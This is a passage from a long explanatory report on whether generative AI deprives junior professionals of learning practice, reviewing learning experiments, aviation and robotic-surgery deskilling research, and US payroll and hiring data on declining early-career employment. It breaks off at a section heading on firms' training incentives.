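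On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Some of the first gain may also come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking them cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Cheating does not affect the later result, because nobody broke the rules in the second session.

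Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain in test scores of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. The experiments that found harm are therefore not typical of research on students. But many researchers in this field test specially designed AI tutors, so the average is weaker evidence about the ordinary chatbots that juniors are likely to use at work.

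Help written by AI can also work when the learner has no chatbot to talk to. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, researchers tested 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who got no help. Human tutors' hints produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison with no help is a weak test for entry-level work, though, since a junior at a good firm can ask a senior colleague.

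In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a team at Tsinghua University compared three ways of learning with the same AI model. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a chatbot told to act as a teacher, and the third used the team's own system, also called AI Cosmos, in which several AI agents take roles such as explainer and mentor. In a trial on preparing for the bar exam, average scores rose from one legal test to the next by 15.7 percentage points with the ordinary chatbot, 18.5 with the teacher chatbot and 22.8 with AI Cosmos. The difference between AI Cosmos and the ordinary chatbot was significant, but the difference between AI Cosmos and the teacher chatbot was not. In a follow-up after about four weeks, with only 18 people per group, the differences were no longer significant.

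In the team's second trial, 54 students completed a course in competitive programming. One group used AI Cosmos, which let them write, run and repair code while they talked to the agents. A week later, this group averaged 68 out of 100 on new problems, against 61.5 for students with the ordinary chatbot and 49.8 for those with the teacher, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Experts who did not know which system each student had used also judged whether the code implemented the right method, and on that measure AI Cosmos students did significantly better than those with the teacher.

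The makers of AI Cosmos ran both trials. In the legal trial, they left out 20 of the 131 students for engaging too little, which can make the groups less comparable. Neither trial had a group without AI, so the results may help someone choose between AI tools, but they cannot show whether a law student learns more with AI than without it.

### Why the results differ

The main difference may be which part of the work the AI takes over. Contractor and Reyes tested students on their knowledge of a topic. AI users spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, so the AI mostly took over the part that mattered less for the test. Shen and Tamkin tested programmers on how Trio works, which they would have learned by coding and making mistakes, and the AI could do that coding for them. An associate who has AI format her contract memo probably loses little, but if she has it find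 the unusual clauses, she loses the part of the task that trains her.

Learning also depends on whether the tool gives the answer. The Turkish trial is the best evidence, because the researchers decided which students got which chatbot. Contractor and Reyes saw the same pattern among students who chose how to use AI. The 9 percent of AI users who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than those of students who never had it. Withholding answers may not be enough, though. In the Tsinghua programming trial, the chatbot acting as a teacher also refused to give complete solutions, and its students had the lowest average.

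Many people recommend that learners try a problem before asking AI. This would preserve the desirable difficulties that seem to help people remember, but none of these experiments separately tested the effect of trying first. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the seven programmers who asked only about concepts and wrote their own code did well, but the highest scores came from the two who had the AI generate code first and then asked questions until they understood it. Trying first may still be a good rule because it forces people to think, and results from two people are only weak evidence against it.

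The effect may also depend on what learners already know. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with practising patent lawyers. After drafting with AI, senior lawyers did better than a comparison group on a later task without AI, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. The juniors had more good scores and more poor ones than their comparison group. One possible reason is that lawyers can't learn from an AI draft until they have enough expertise to tell what is good or bad about it.

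The answer also depends on when researchers test people, because AI can raise their scores while they use it without reliably improving how they do alone later. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with a board game in which players try to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Players with AI help finished with about 27 discs on average, against 22 for those without. In later rounds without AI, they had no reliable advantage, and those who had done better with help tended to do worse on their own (a correlation of about −0.31).

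### Do learners notice?

A junior can change how she uses AI if she knows she is learning too little, but the students in the Turkish trial apparently could not tell. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who had AI help, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. In the board game experiment, players with AI also rated their performance higher. They did perform better in that round, but they could easily mistake the AI's contribution for their own skill.

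*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles. People's results with AI overestimated how well they did afterwards without it. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help, so this difference does not prove that AI held them back.

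People do not always overrate themselves, however. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI correctly reported learning more than those with it. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI scored higher on the first test but rated their own knowledge no higher than the others did. These students estimated roughly correctly how much AI had changed their scores, while students who had not been allowed to use it guessed too high. So it may be unfair to assume that juniors who use AI misjudge how much they have learned, but a manager who sees only the finished work has even less information to judge by than they do.

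### The missing years

Shen and Tamkin point out that skill forms over months or years, while their experiment took about an hour. The patent-lawyer trial lasted three months. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers almost three years of use of a commercial mathematics platform after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. But the students were not training for a profession, nobody assigned them to use AI, and FutureEd notes that the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

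Very few of these researchers tested whether people can find mistakes in an AI's work long after their training, which is what the professions will need from them. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest, but the programmers answered them within minutes of finishing the tasks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews much of the same research and concludes that none of it can replace a delayed test of how well people check an AI's work.

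No experiment has yet followed juniors who learned with AI, and others who learned without it, until they were senior enough to review someone else's work. Such an experiment would be hard to run, because few employers would keep AI from half of their new staff for five years, and the tools would change many times before it ended. Even juniors who started work when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 have been in the job for only about four years, which is too short to show what kind of seniors they will become.

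## What happened when earlier technology took over beginners' practice?

Some older technologies that took over people's practice have been in use for decades, unlike generative AI. Autopilots took over most of the flying in airliners, and surgical robots left trainee surgeons with little operating to do. Calculators took over arithmetic and compilers took over writing machine instructions, and few people now regret either change. These cases suggest when a profession can safely lose a skill, although the best research on them covers small groups of pilots and a few hospitals, not whole generations.

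### Pilots who watch the autopilot

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, and when pilots fly by hand, a display called the flight director shows them which way to steer. A flight management computer keeps track of the route and turns the aircraft at each point along it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested what pilots could still do without these systems. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a NASA simulator and switched the systems off in different combinations. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer.

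The pilots' physical flying skills had lasted well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. When they flew that way on the approach to the airport area, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities, compared with never on autopilot. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not significant.

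Navigation was much worse. All the pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacons in training, but none still practised it. When they had to do it again, only one got through the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after aborting the landing. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next. They still knew how to use the equipment, since all but one tuned the beacon correctly.

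The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and made some instruments give false readings. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong, but fewer worked out what. When the heading indicator drifted, 15 of the 16 mentioned a problem, nine diagnosed it and six followed the faulty instrument off course. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, half the pilots set off the warning of an approaching stall at least four times.

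A 1971 experiment found the same split. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. As Casner and colleagues describe it, the pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of a flight. Checking an AI's work is closer to diagnosing a faulty instrument than to holding an aircraft level, so the skills professionals need for it may also fade without practice.

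Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots can slow this decline by following what the automation is doing. About every two minutes during the flights, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). But with only 16 pilots this is weak evidence, and those who were less skilled to begin with may also have been more easily distracted.

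This experiment is about deskilling, since all 16 pilots had practised hand-flying and beacon navigation extensively during their training. The researchers warn that their findings may no longer hold if flight schools put less emphasis on manual skills. So aviation offers little evidence about pilots who never learned to fly by hand, largely because the profession kept training beginners in aircraft they had to fly themselves, even as airline cockpits became automated. In law or software, by contrast, people are encountering AI from their first day at work.

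### Did the aviation rules work?

In 2013 the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tried to protect pilots' manual skills. It advised airlines to encourage hand-flying when conditions allow, and issued a rule requiring more simulator training for stalls and other rare emergencies. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general noted in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* that automation was in use for an estimated 90 percent of flight time. According to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring*, published the same year, the auditors found that the FAA had no sufficient process for assessing how well pilots could fly manually or monitor the automation. Without such a process, the FAA could hardly tell whether its advice had worked.

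Practising by hand may not preserve a skill if a computer still makes the decisions. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, and the researchers thought this was probably not enough to keep their instrument skills sharp. A pilot following the flight director steers by hand, but the computer decides where to steer. Similarly, programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who retyped the AI's code learned no more than those who pasted it.

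Seven of the pilots had also practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airlines' regular training, but they handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so this is a reason to vary the training rather than drop it.

The best-known US rule sets a minimum number of flight hours. Congress tightened the requirements for airline pilots after a Colgan Air regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, killing 50 people. Before the rule took effect in 2013, regional airlines often hired first officers, the second-in-command pilots, with as little as 250 hours of flying, according to ALPA (2026), the pilots' union. First officers now need 1,500 hours, with some exceptions.

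The crash was weak evidence for a 1,500-hour minimum. Investigators gave the probable cause as the captain's inappropriate response to a stall warning. The first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours when Colgan hired her, so the rule would have delayed her hiring, but she had 2,244 by the time of the crash, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Supporters point to the safety record since then. FLYING's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training* quotes ALPA as saying that US passenger airlines had not, at that point, had a fatal accident since Congress passed the law in 2010. The magazine adds that nobody has produced solid data showing that the hours requirement was responsible. Fatal crashes were already rare, and the same law changed other parts of pilot training. ALPA has an interest in the rule, because a smaller supply of new pilots may help its members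 in pay negotiations.

Training records do not clearly favour more hours either. Researchers who followed new US airline pilots found that those with 1,500 hours or fewer needed less extra training than those with more. The pilots with fewer hours may have been taught better, since under the rule most of them come from the military or approved aviation courses. The Air Current doubts that anyone will ever link flight hours firmly to accidents, because pilots and their experience vary so much. But it suggests that the rule may have helped indirectly by making it easier for pilots to resist commercial pressure.

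### Surgeons who watch the robot

Robotic surgery is a closer parallel to the worry about AI because it affected people who were still learning. A surgeon at a console several metres from the patient controls the robot's arms, which hold the instruments. The robot is not AI and makes no decisions. Matt Beane, who studies how people work with new technology, spent two years observing robotic and traditional operations at five US hospitals and interviewed staff at 13 others. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), he reports that the usual way of training surgeons worked well in traditional surgery but failed in robotic surgery.

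In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs an assistant. This is usually a resident, a doctor training in a specialty, who starts with easier steps and takes on harder ones over the years. With the robot, one surgeon can do nearly everything alone. In *Beyond safety* (2015), an early article on his fieldwork, Beane estimated that residents spent a tenth to a twentieth as much time operating in robotic surgery as in open surgery. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020), he writes that a resident might get 15 minutes at the controls during a four-hour operation. Residents spent most of the remaining time watching a screen, and a chief of urology told him that watching doesn't make someone a surgeon.

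Watching a robotic operation also teaches less than watching an open one. In open surgery, the resident stands beside or across from the surgeon and can see where each finger goes. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* points out that she cannot see the surgeon's movements when he is at a console. So she misses much of what Polanyi's apprentice picked up from the master.

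The senior surgeons had good reasons to keep control. Once the resident's help was optional, each operation was probably safer without it. Beane saw an expert remove lymph nodes in ten minutes and a resident take forty to do the same. A slower operation keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer, and the senior surgeon is responsible for any mistakes. The manufacturer introduced a second console so that surgeons could hand over the controls and take them back, but Beane did not find that residents operated noticeably more in hospitals that had one.

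A small number of residents became competent anyway, using methods the profession did not approve of, which Beane calls "shadow learning". They specialised in robotic surgery early, so they got less general training, and they rehearsed away from patients more than their teachers thought proper. They also found places to operate with little supervision. Some urology residents, for example, took placements in departments whose senior surgeons had less experience with the robot, and so were less able to notice a resident's mistakes and more willing to let her operate. This gave the residents practice, but patients would probably not want a trainee operating under a supervisor who was less able to notice her mistakes.

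Beane's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (2018) describes how the few residents who learned successfully got more time at the console, which left less for their peers. Beane notes that those peers could still legally perform robotic surgery once they had qualified. He also found that the supply of experts was falling relative to demand. US surgeons performed more than 693,000 robotic operations in 2017, up 73 percent from 2012, according to UCSB College of Engineering's *Shining Light Shadow Learning*.

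Beane's evidence that residents lost practice is much stronger than his evidence that patients were harmed. He compared open and robotic surgery in the same hospitals, so limits on residents' working hours, which reduced practice in both, cannot explain the difference between them. But he did not follow a whole year's graduates and measure their patients' results. *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* describes one new surgeon who took seven hours over a robotic operation that should have taken three. Her patient lost about ten times as much blood as he would have with her teacher. This case shows what can go wrong, but not how often. Researchers counted 144 deaths nationally in more than 1.7 million robotic procedures between 2000 and 2013, but that total doesn't show how the surgeons had trained, so it can't settle the question either.

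The profession has since begun to organise robotic training. In 2024, Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues recommended in *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery* that residency programmes have a formal robotic curriculum, with a director and tests of basic skills. UCSF's *Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) gives residents work both at the bedside and at the console. Surgeons had by then been using the robots for more than two decades, so many of today's robotic surgeons qualified before these changes.

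An AI system could affect junior lawyers in a similar way, even if it can't do all their work, by making a senior lawyer fast enough that she no longer needs an associate's help. Each client might be better served, as the patients in Beane's study probably were, while fewer associates learned the job.

### Calculators and compilers

People often point to calculators when someone worries about losing skills to machines, and there is good evidence that calculators did little harm in schools. Ellington's dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), pooled the results of 53 studies, and her expanded 2003 review covered 54. Drijvers, a researcher in mathematics education, summarises this work as showing that pupils got better at both calculation and problem solving when calculators were an integral part of their lessons and tests.

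Better scores on tests that allow calculators are weak evidence of what pupils can do without them. Ellington's results for tests without calculators were mixed, but she did not find that calculator use held back pupils' mathematical skills. Her findings are more reassuring than those of most of the AI experiments, but the calculator took over only part of the pupils' practice. They still had mathematics lessons, in which teachers explained how arithmetic works and set problems that pupils had to think through before they knew what to type.

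Most programmers stopped learning to write assembly language after compilers took over the work. Early programmers often wrote in assembly, in which each line usually stands for one instruction to the processor. From the 1950s onwards, they could write in languages closer to mathematics or English and have a program called a compiler translate the result. Most programmers today could not write a large program in assembly, and they rarely need to. No experiment tested whether anything was lost, so the evidence is the history of the field, in which programmers went on to build far larger systems than anyone could have written in assembly.

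Most programmers can work without knowing assembly language because they seldom need it to judge the compiler's work. A compiler follows published rules about what each statement means, and if it has a fault, someone can correct it once for everybody. When a program goes wrong, the cause is nearly always in the programmer's own code, so she can find it without reading the machine instructions. A few specialists still know assembly language, mainly people who build compilers, write operating systems or look for security flaws. They are enough because one good compiler serves millions of programmers.

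The remaining work also gave beginners plenty of practice. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply, and a programmer with a compiler still has to decide what the program should do. Both tools took over procedures that people could write down completely. An AI system asked to review a contract or write a program makes many of the decisions itself.

### When can a profession afford to lose a skill?

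The four cases differ in how far people can rely on the tool, who needs the old skill when the tool fails, who pays for replacement practice, and who can insist on that practice.

| Technology | How reliable is it? | Who needs the old skill if it fails? | Who pays for practice? | Who sets the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit automation | Very reliable, with rare failures | The pilots, often within seconds | New pilots at first, then airlines | A national regulator |
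| Surgical robots | The result depends on the surgeon | The surgeon, who may have to finish by open surgery | Often residents, in their own time | Mainly hospitals and training programmes |
| Calculators | Exact, if the user presses the right keys | The pupil, who can redo the sum | Schools | Education authorities and exam boards |
| Compilers | Very rarely wrong | A few specialists | Mostly the specialists and their employers | Nobody needs to |

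Losing a skill can be dangerous even when the technology that replaces it is reliable. Cockpit automation is highly reliable, which is one reason pilots get so little practice flying without it. Compilers are also reliable, but they are a safer case because their users can test the result and have time to fix it. Current AI systems are less reliable than either, and their mistakes in a contract or a diagnosis can look sensible. Better models will make fewer errors, but if the remaining ones are rare and hard to spot, reviewers will become more like pilots, who have to handle rare failures with little practice.

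Whether people need the old skill when the tool fails depends on the task. A lawyer checking an AI's reading of a contract needs much the same judgment as she would to read the contract herself. A programmer can sometimes check AI-written code by running it, even if she couldn't have written it, just as she can with a compiler's output. This is more encouraging for small, well-tested programs than for legal advice or a diagnosis, and even with programs someone has to know what to test.

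Replacement practice also takes money and time, and the people who benefit from the technology do not always provide them. Airlines pay for their pilots' simulator sessions, but at most of the hospitals Beane studied, residents who wanted to use a simulator had to give up sleep or time with their families. He also found that residents had to learn both open and robotic surgery without enough time for both, and often mastered neither. Juniors who have to learn to work both with and without AI could easily face the same problem. They are less likely to make up the practice they lose to AI as long as employers leave them to practise in their own time.

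Licensing bodies could require doctors and lawyers to practise or take examinations without AI, and no employer could gain an advantage by skipping these requirements. Most programmers need no licence, so this wouldn't work for them. But even a strong regulator can choose a poor measure. The FAA can easily check that a pilot has flown 1,500 hours, but the transport department's auditors doubted that the agency could assess her manual skills. A licensing body that required 1,500 hours of contract review without AI might have the same difficulty, since an associate could complete them all without anyone telling her which clauses she had misjudged.

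## Are fewer beginners being hired, and is AI the cause?

In the United States, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the others. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused, because interest rates rose, remote work spread and technology companies ended a hiring boom around the same time.

People often mix up three claims: that employers offer fewer junior jobs, that junior jobs now consist of different tasks, and that juniors learn less in each job. Most of the data concern only the number of jobs.

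### What the payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms with more than 26 million workers. The August 2026 revision follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

The study compares occupations by their AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up, whether or not any employer uses it. Its main scores come from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rate the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. Software developers and customer service representatives have high scores, and home health aides have low ones. The researchers ranked occupations by score and divided them into five groups. According to the Stanford Digital Economy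 Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main figures every month, the most exposed group had 38 percent of the jobs in the sample in November 2022.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while in the other three groups it rose by about 10 percent. If the exposed groups had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have had about 110 young workers for every 100 at the start. They had about 89, or 19 percent fewer. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

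The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations after 2022. Young workers already in those occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs in the same period, as did other young workers. Reduced hiring is easier on current staff than layoffs would be, but it means that some people never get the first job in which they would have learned the profession.

The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Anthropic publishes data on how often users of its AI system, Claude, do this rather than work on a task together with it. Young people's employment grew less in occupations where users handed over tasks more often, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation. The relationship was weaker for workers in their late twenties and close to zero for those over 50. Working together with Claude had no such link with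 young people's employment. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI is involved. But people may hand over mainly simple tasks, and employers could have cut back on simple work for reasons unrelated to AI.

### From 13 percent to 19 percent

The first version of the study, in August 2025, estimated the gap at 13 percent. It used a statistical model to compare young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hit the whole firm, such as a fall in sales. The 19 percent figure doesn't include this adjustment. By the newer, simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by 4 percentage points in a year, rather than the 6 that comparing 13 with 19 would suggest.

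The within-firm estimate has become less certain. The revision improved how jobs are matched to exposure scores and filled in missing occupation codes. Under the original rules for selecting firms, the revised data show a decline of only about 5 percent in the most exposed group, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.26), and a significant decline of about 12 percent in the second most exposed group. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the most exposed group to have the larger decline. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), which summarizes the revision, acknowledges that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

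### How far the figures can be trusted

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect. They note that exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell back to roughly its 2018–2019 position by November 2022. The relative decline then continued for about another 17 points, further than a return to normal would have taken it.

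Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and adjusting for this reduced the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percent to 9 percent, which was only marginally significant. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect. Alternatively, graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have a degree, employment fell overall and exposure made less difference. These occupations include many of the professions where people worry about losing the tasks that beginners learn from.

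The gap is also smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 percentage points in the payroll sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey figure was not significantly different from zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of that difference.

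Government employment records support the general pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, but stayed stable in less exposed industries.

This evidence fits some professions better than others. Few new American doctors and only some new lawyers are aged 22 to 25, because both professions require a postgraduate degree. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, the most exposed occupations fell behind the least exposed by 5 to 7 percent, depending on the set of firms. Only the larger figure was clearly significant. The exposed groups also include many jobs, such as receptionist and bank teller, that rarely lead to expert work.

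### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) counts a firm as an AI adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, because exposure scores don't measure whether an employer uses AI. The May 2026 version covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, mostly through their LinkedIn résumés, up from nearly 62 million workers in the first version (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025). By March 2025, about 10,400 of the firms had adopted AI by this definition. They made up less than 4 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs.

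Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no break from its earlier trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger got a similar result when they compared juniors with seniors in the same firm, which rules out shocks that affected a firm's whole workforce equally as the explanation. Here too, the decline came mainly from less hiring.

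These results are more convincing than a comparison of occupations, but firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that particularly affect juniors. The decline also started within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, though they could not test this directly. If employers expected too much of AI, junior hiring may recover.

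### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that higher interest rates are a better explanation than AI. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in how people see AI. They found that job ads in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The 2025 payroll study showed a fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers, but almost half of that fall had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for large companies that August.

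Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a general hiring slump can look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because as many people age into them as age out. In the job ads, demand for juniors and seniors in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

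This explains why the young suffer most in a slump, but not why the slump was deeper in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that many exposed jobs are in finance, information and professional services, which they consider sensitive to borrowing costs. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but has little AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes their estimate of the gap. However, their measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss what the 2022 rate increases did to office work. A better argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept growing after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

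The two sides may be right about different years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the decline became significant in their within-firm model only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. Tucker estimates that monetary policy changes could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025.

### Remote work

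Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. By 2025, the share of new hires going to early-career workers was 8 to 11 percent below its 2019 level in all four countries (University of Warwick, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*). Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms hire fewer juniors into remote teams because juniors are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly there. This fits the finding by Emanuel et al. that young engineers got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues.

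The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because both affect largely the same office jobs. When Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by AI exposure and by remote work, the rankings had a correlation of 0.77. On its own, each predicted a similar fall in juniors' share of new hires. When they included both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also supports their findings. The economist David Deming notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026) that juniors' share of hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

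Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same model on their payroll data and got the opposite result. The effect of AI grew when they added remote work to the model, and remote work no longer predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found a gap among jobs that are hard to do from home. The two teams used different data, and Lambert and Schindler defined juniors by role and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age. Neither result settles the question, because the two possible causes are so closely correlated that such differences can change which one appears responsible.

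Other research also points to remote work. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) reports that researchers at the New York Fed linked as much as 64 percent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic to jobs that people can do remotely. Many of those jobs are also exposed to AI, so this figure alone does not rule out AI as a cause.

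If remote work is the main cause, beginners still lose practice, but employers can do more about it, for example by bringing juniors and their supervisors into the office on the same days. Lambert and Schindler find their result encouraging because better management could solve much of the problem. They also stress that the result does not rule out large effects of AI on employment.

### Over-hiring in technology

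Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023. A US tax change that took effect in 2022 also stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of software development, which may have discouraged them from hiring programmers. Both could have reduced junior hiring in software even if AI had no effect.

But they cannot explain the pattern in other fields. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap was essentially unchanged when they excluded computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they excluded technology firms. Over-hiring may still explain a good part of the fall in young programmers' employment, which the same researchers attribute to several factors.

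Hiring has also been weak well beyond technology. The economists Rodgers and Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which employers keep their staff but add few people. Higher Ed Dive reports that they attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for skills needed in AI jobs. If they are right, AI hurts beginners by raising the requirements for a first job, even if it does none of their work.

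### Evidence from Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official employment records. According to Lambert and Schindler, the study found little effect on earnings or working hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that early-career employment fell in Denmark, but that the analysis did not find that AI caused the decline. Workplaces that adopted AI showed no change in how many jobs they created or cut.

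Humlum and Vestergaard measured actual AI use, so they were less likely to mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Their study is therefore some of the best evidence against AI as the cause of the early decline. But their results extend only to about the end of 2024, so they could not have detected a later effect, and the within-firm decline in the US became significant only that year. Danish employers also may not respond to AI as American ones do.

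Brynjolfsson says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that "AI is not the whole story, but it's part of the story". His claim is plausible for the US since 2024, because the gap has kept growing and is largest where people use AI to replace tasks. But AI's part could be small, given the disagreement over remote work and the effect of adjusting for education.

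### Different tasks and less learning

Job ads give some indication of what juniors do at work, which payroll records cannot show. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match a sample of ads to standard lists of tasks. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less likely to appear in ads for junior jobs at firms that had adopted AI, with no similar change for senior jobs. The researchers found no measurable movement of senior tasks into junior jobs, which some people hope will happen as AI frees juniors for more advanced work.

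Job ads are an imperfect record of work, since a firm may stop mentioning document review and still expect its juniors to do it with AI. They also don't show whether the tasks no longer mentioned were important to juniors' development.

None of these datasets measures how much a junior learns. A payroll record looks the same whether an analyst builds a financial model herself or accepts one from an AI system. Pay data also reveal little about learning, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between AI exposure and young workers' starting salaries. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior staff at firms that adopted AI were promoted slightly more often, which could mean that they learned faster, or only that their employers had fewer juniors to choose from.

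If beginners learn less on the job, that could matter more than the fall in hiring. A profession with 19 percent fewer beginners than it would otherwise have had would still produce most of its next generation of experts, provided those beginners learned as much as before. But if AI does the work that juniors used to learn from, everyone the profession hires could learn less, and employment statistics would not show it.

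## Why would firms stop training people they will need later?

A company that hires fewer beginners saves their salaries immediately but runs short of experienced staff only years later. Executives know this. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, who called replacing junior staff with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard". But a firm that foresees the shortage may still decide not to train people, because they may leave to work for someone else. Economists have studied that decision for decades, and several have recently built models of how AI changes it. These models are mathematical arguments, not evidence, but they show which assumptions the worry about lost training depends on.

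### Becker's problem

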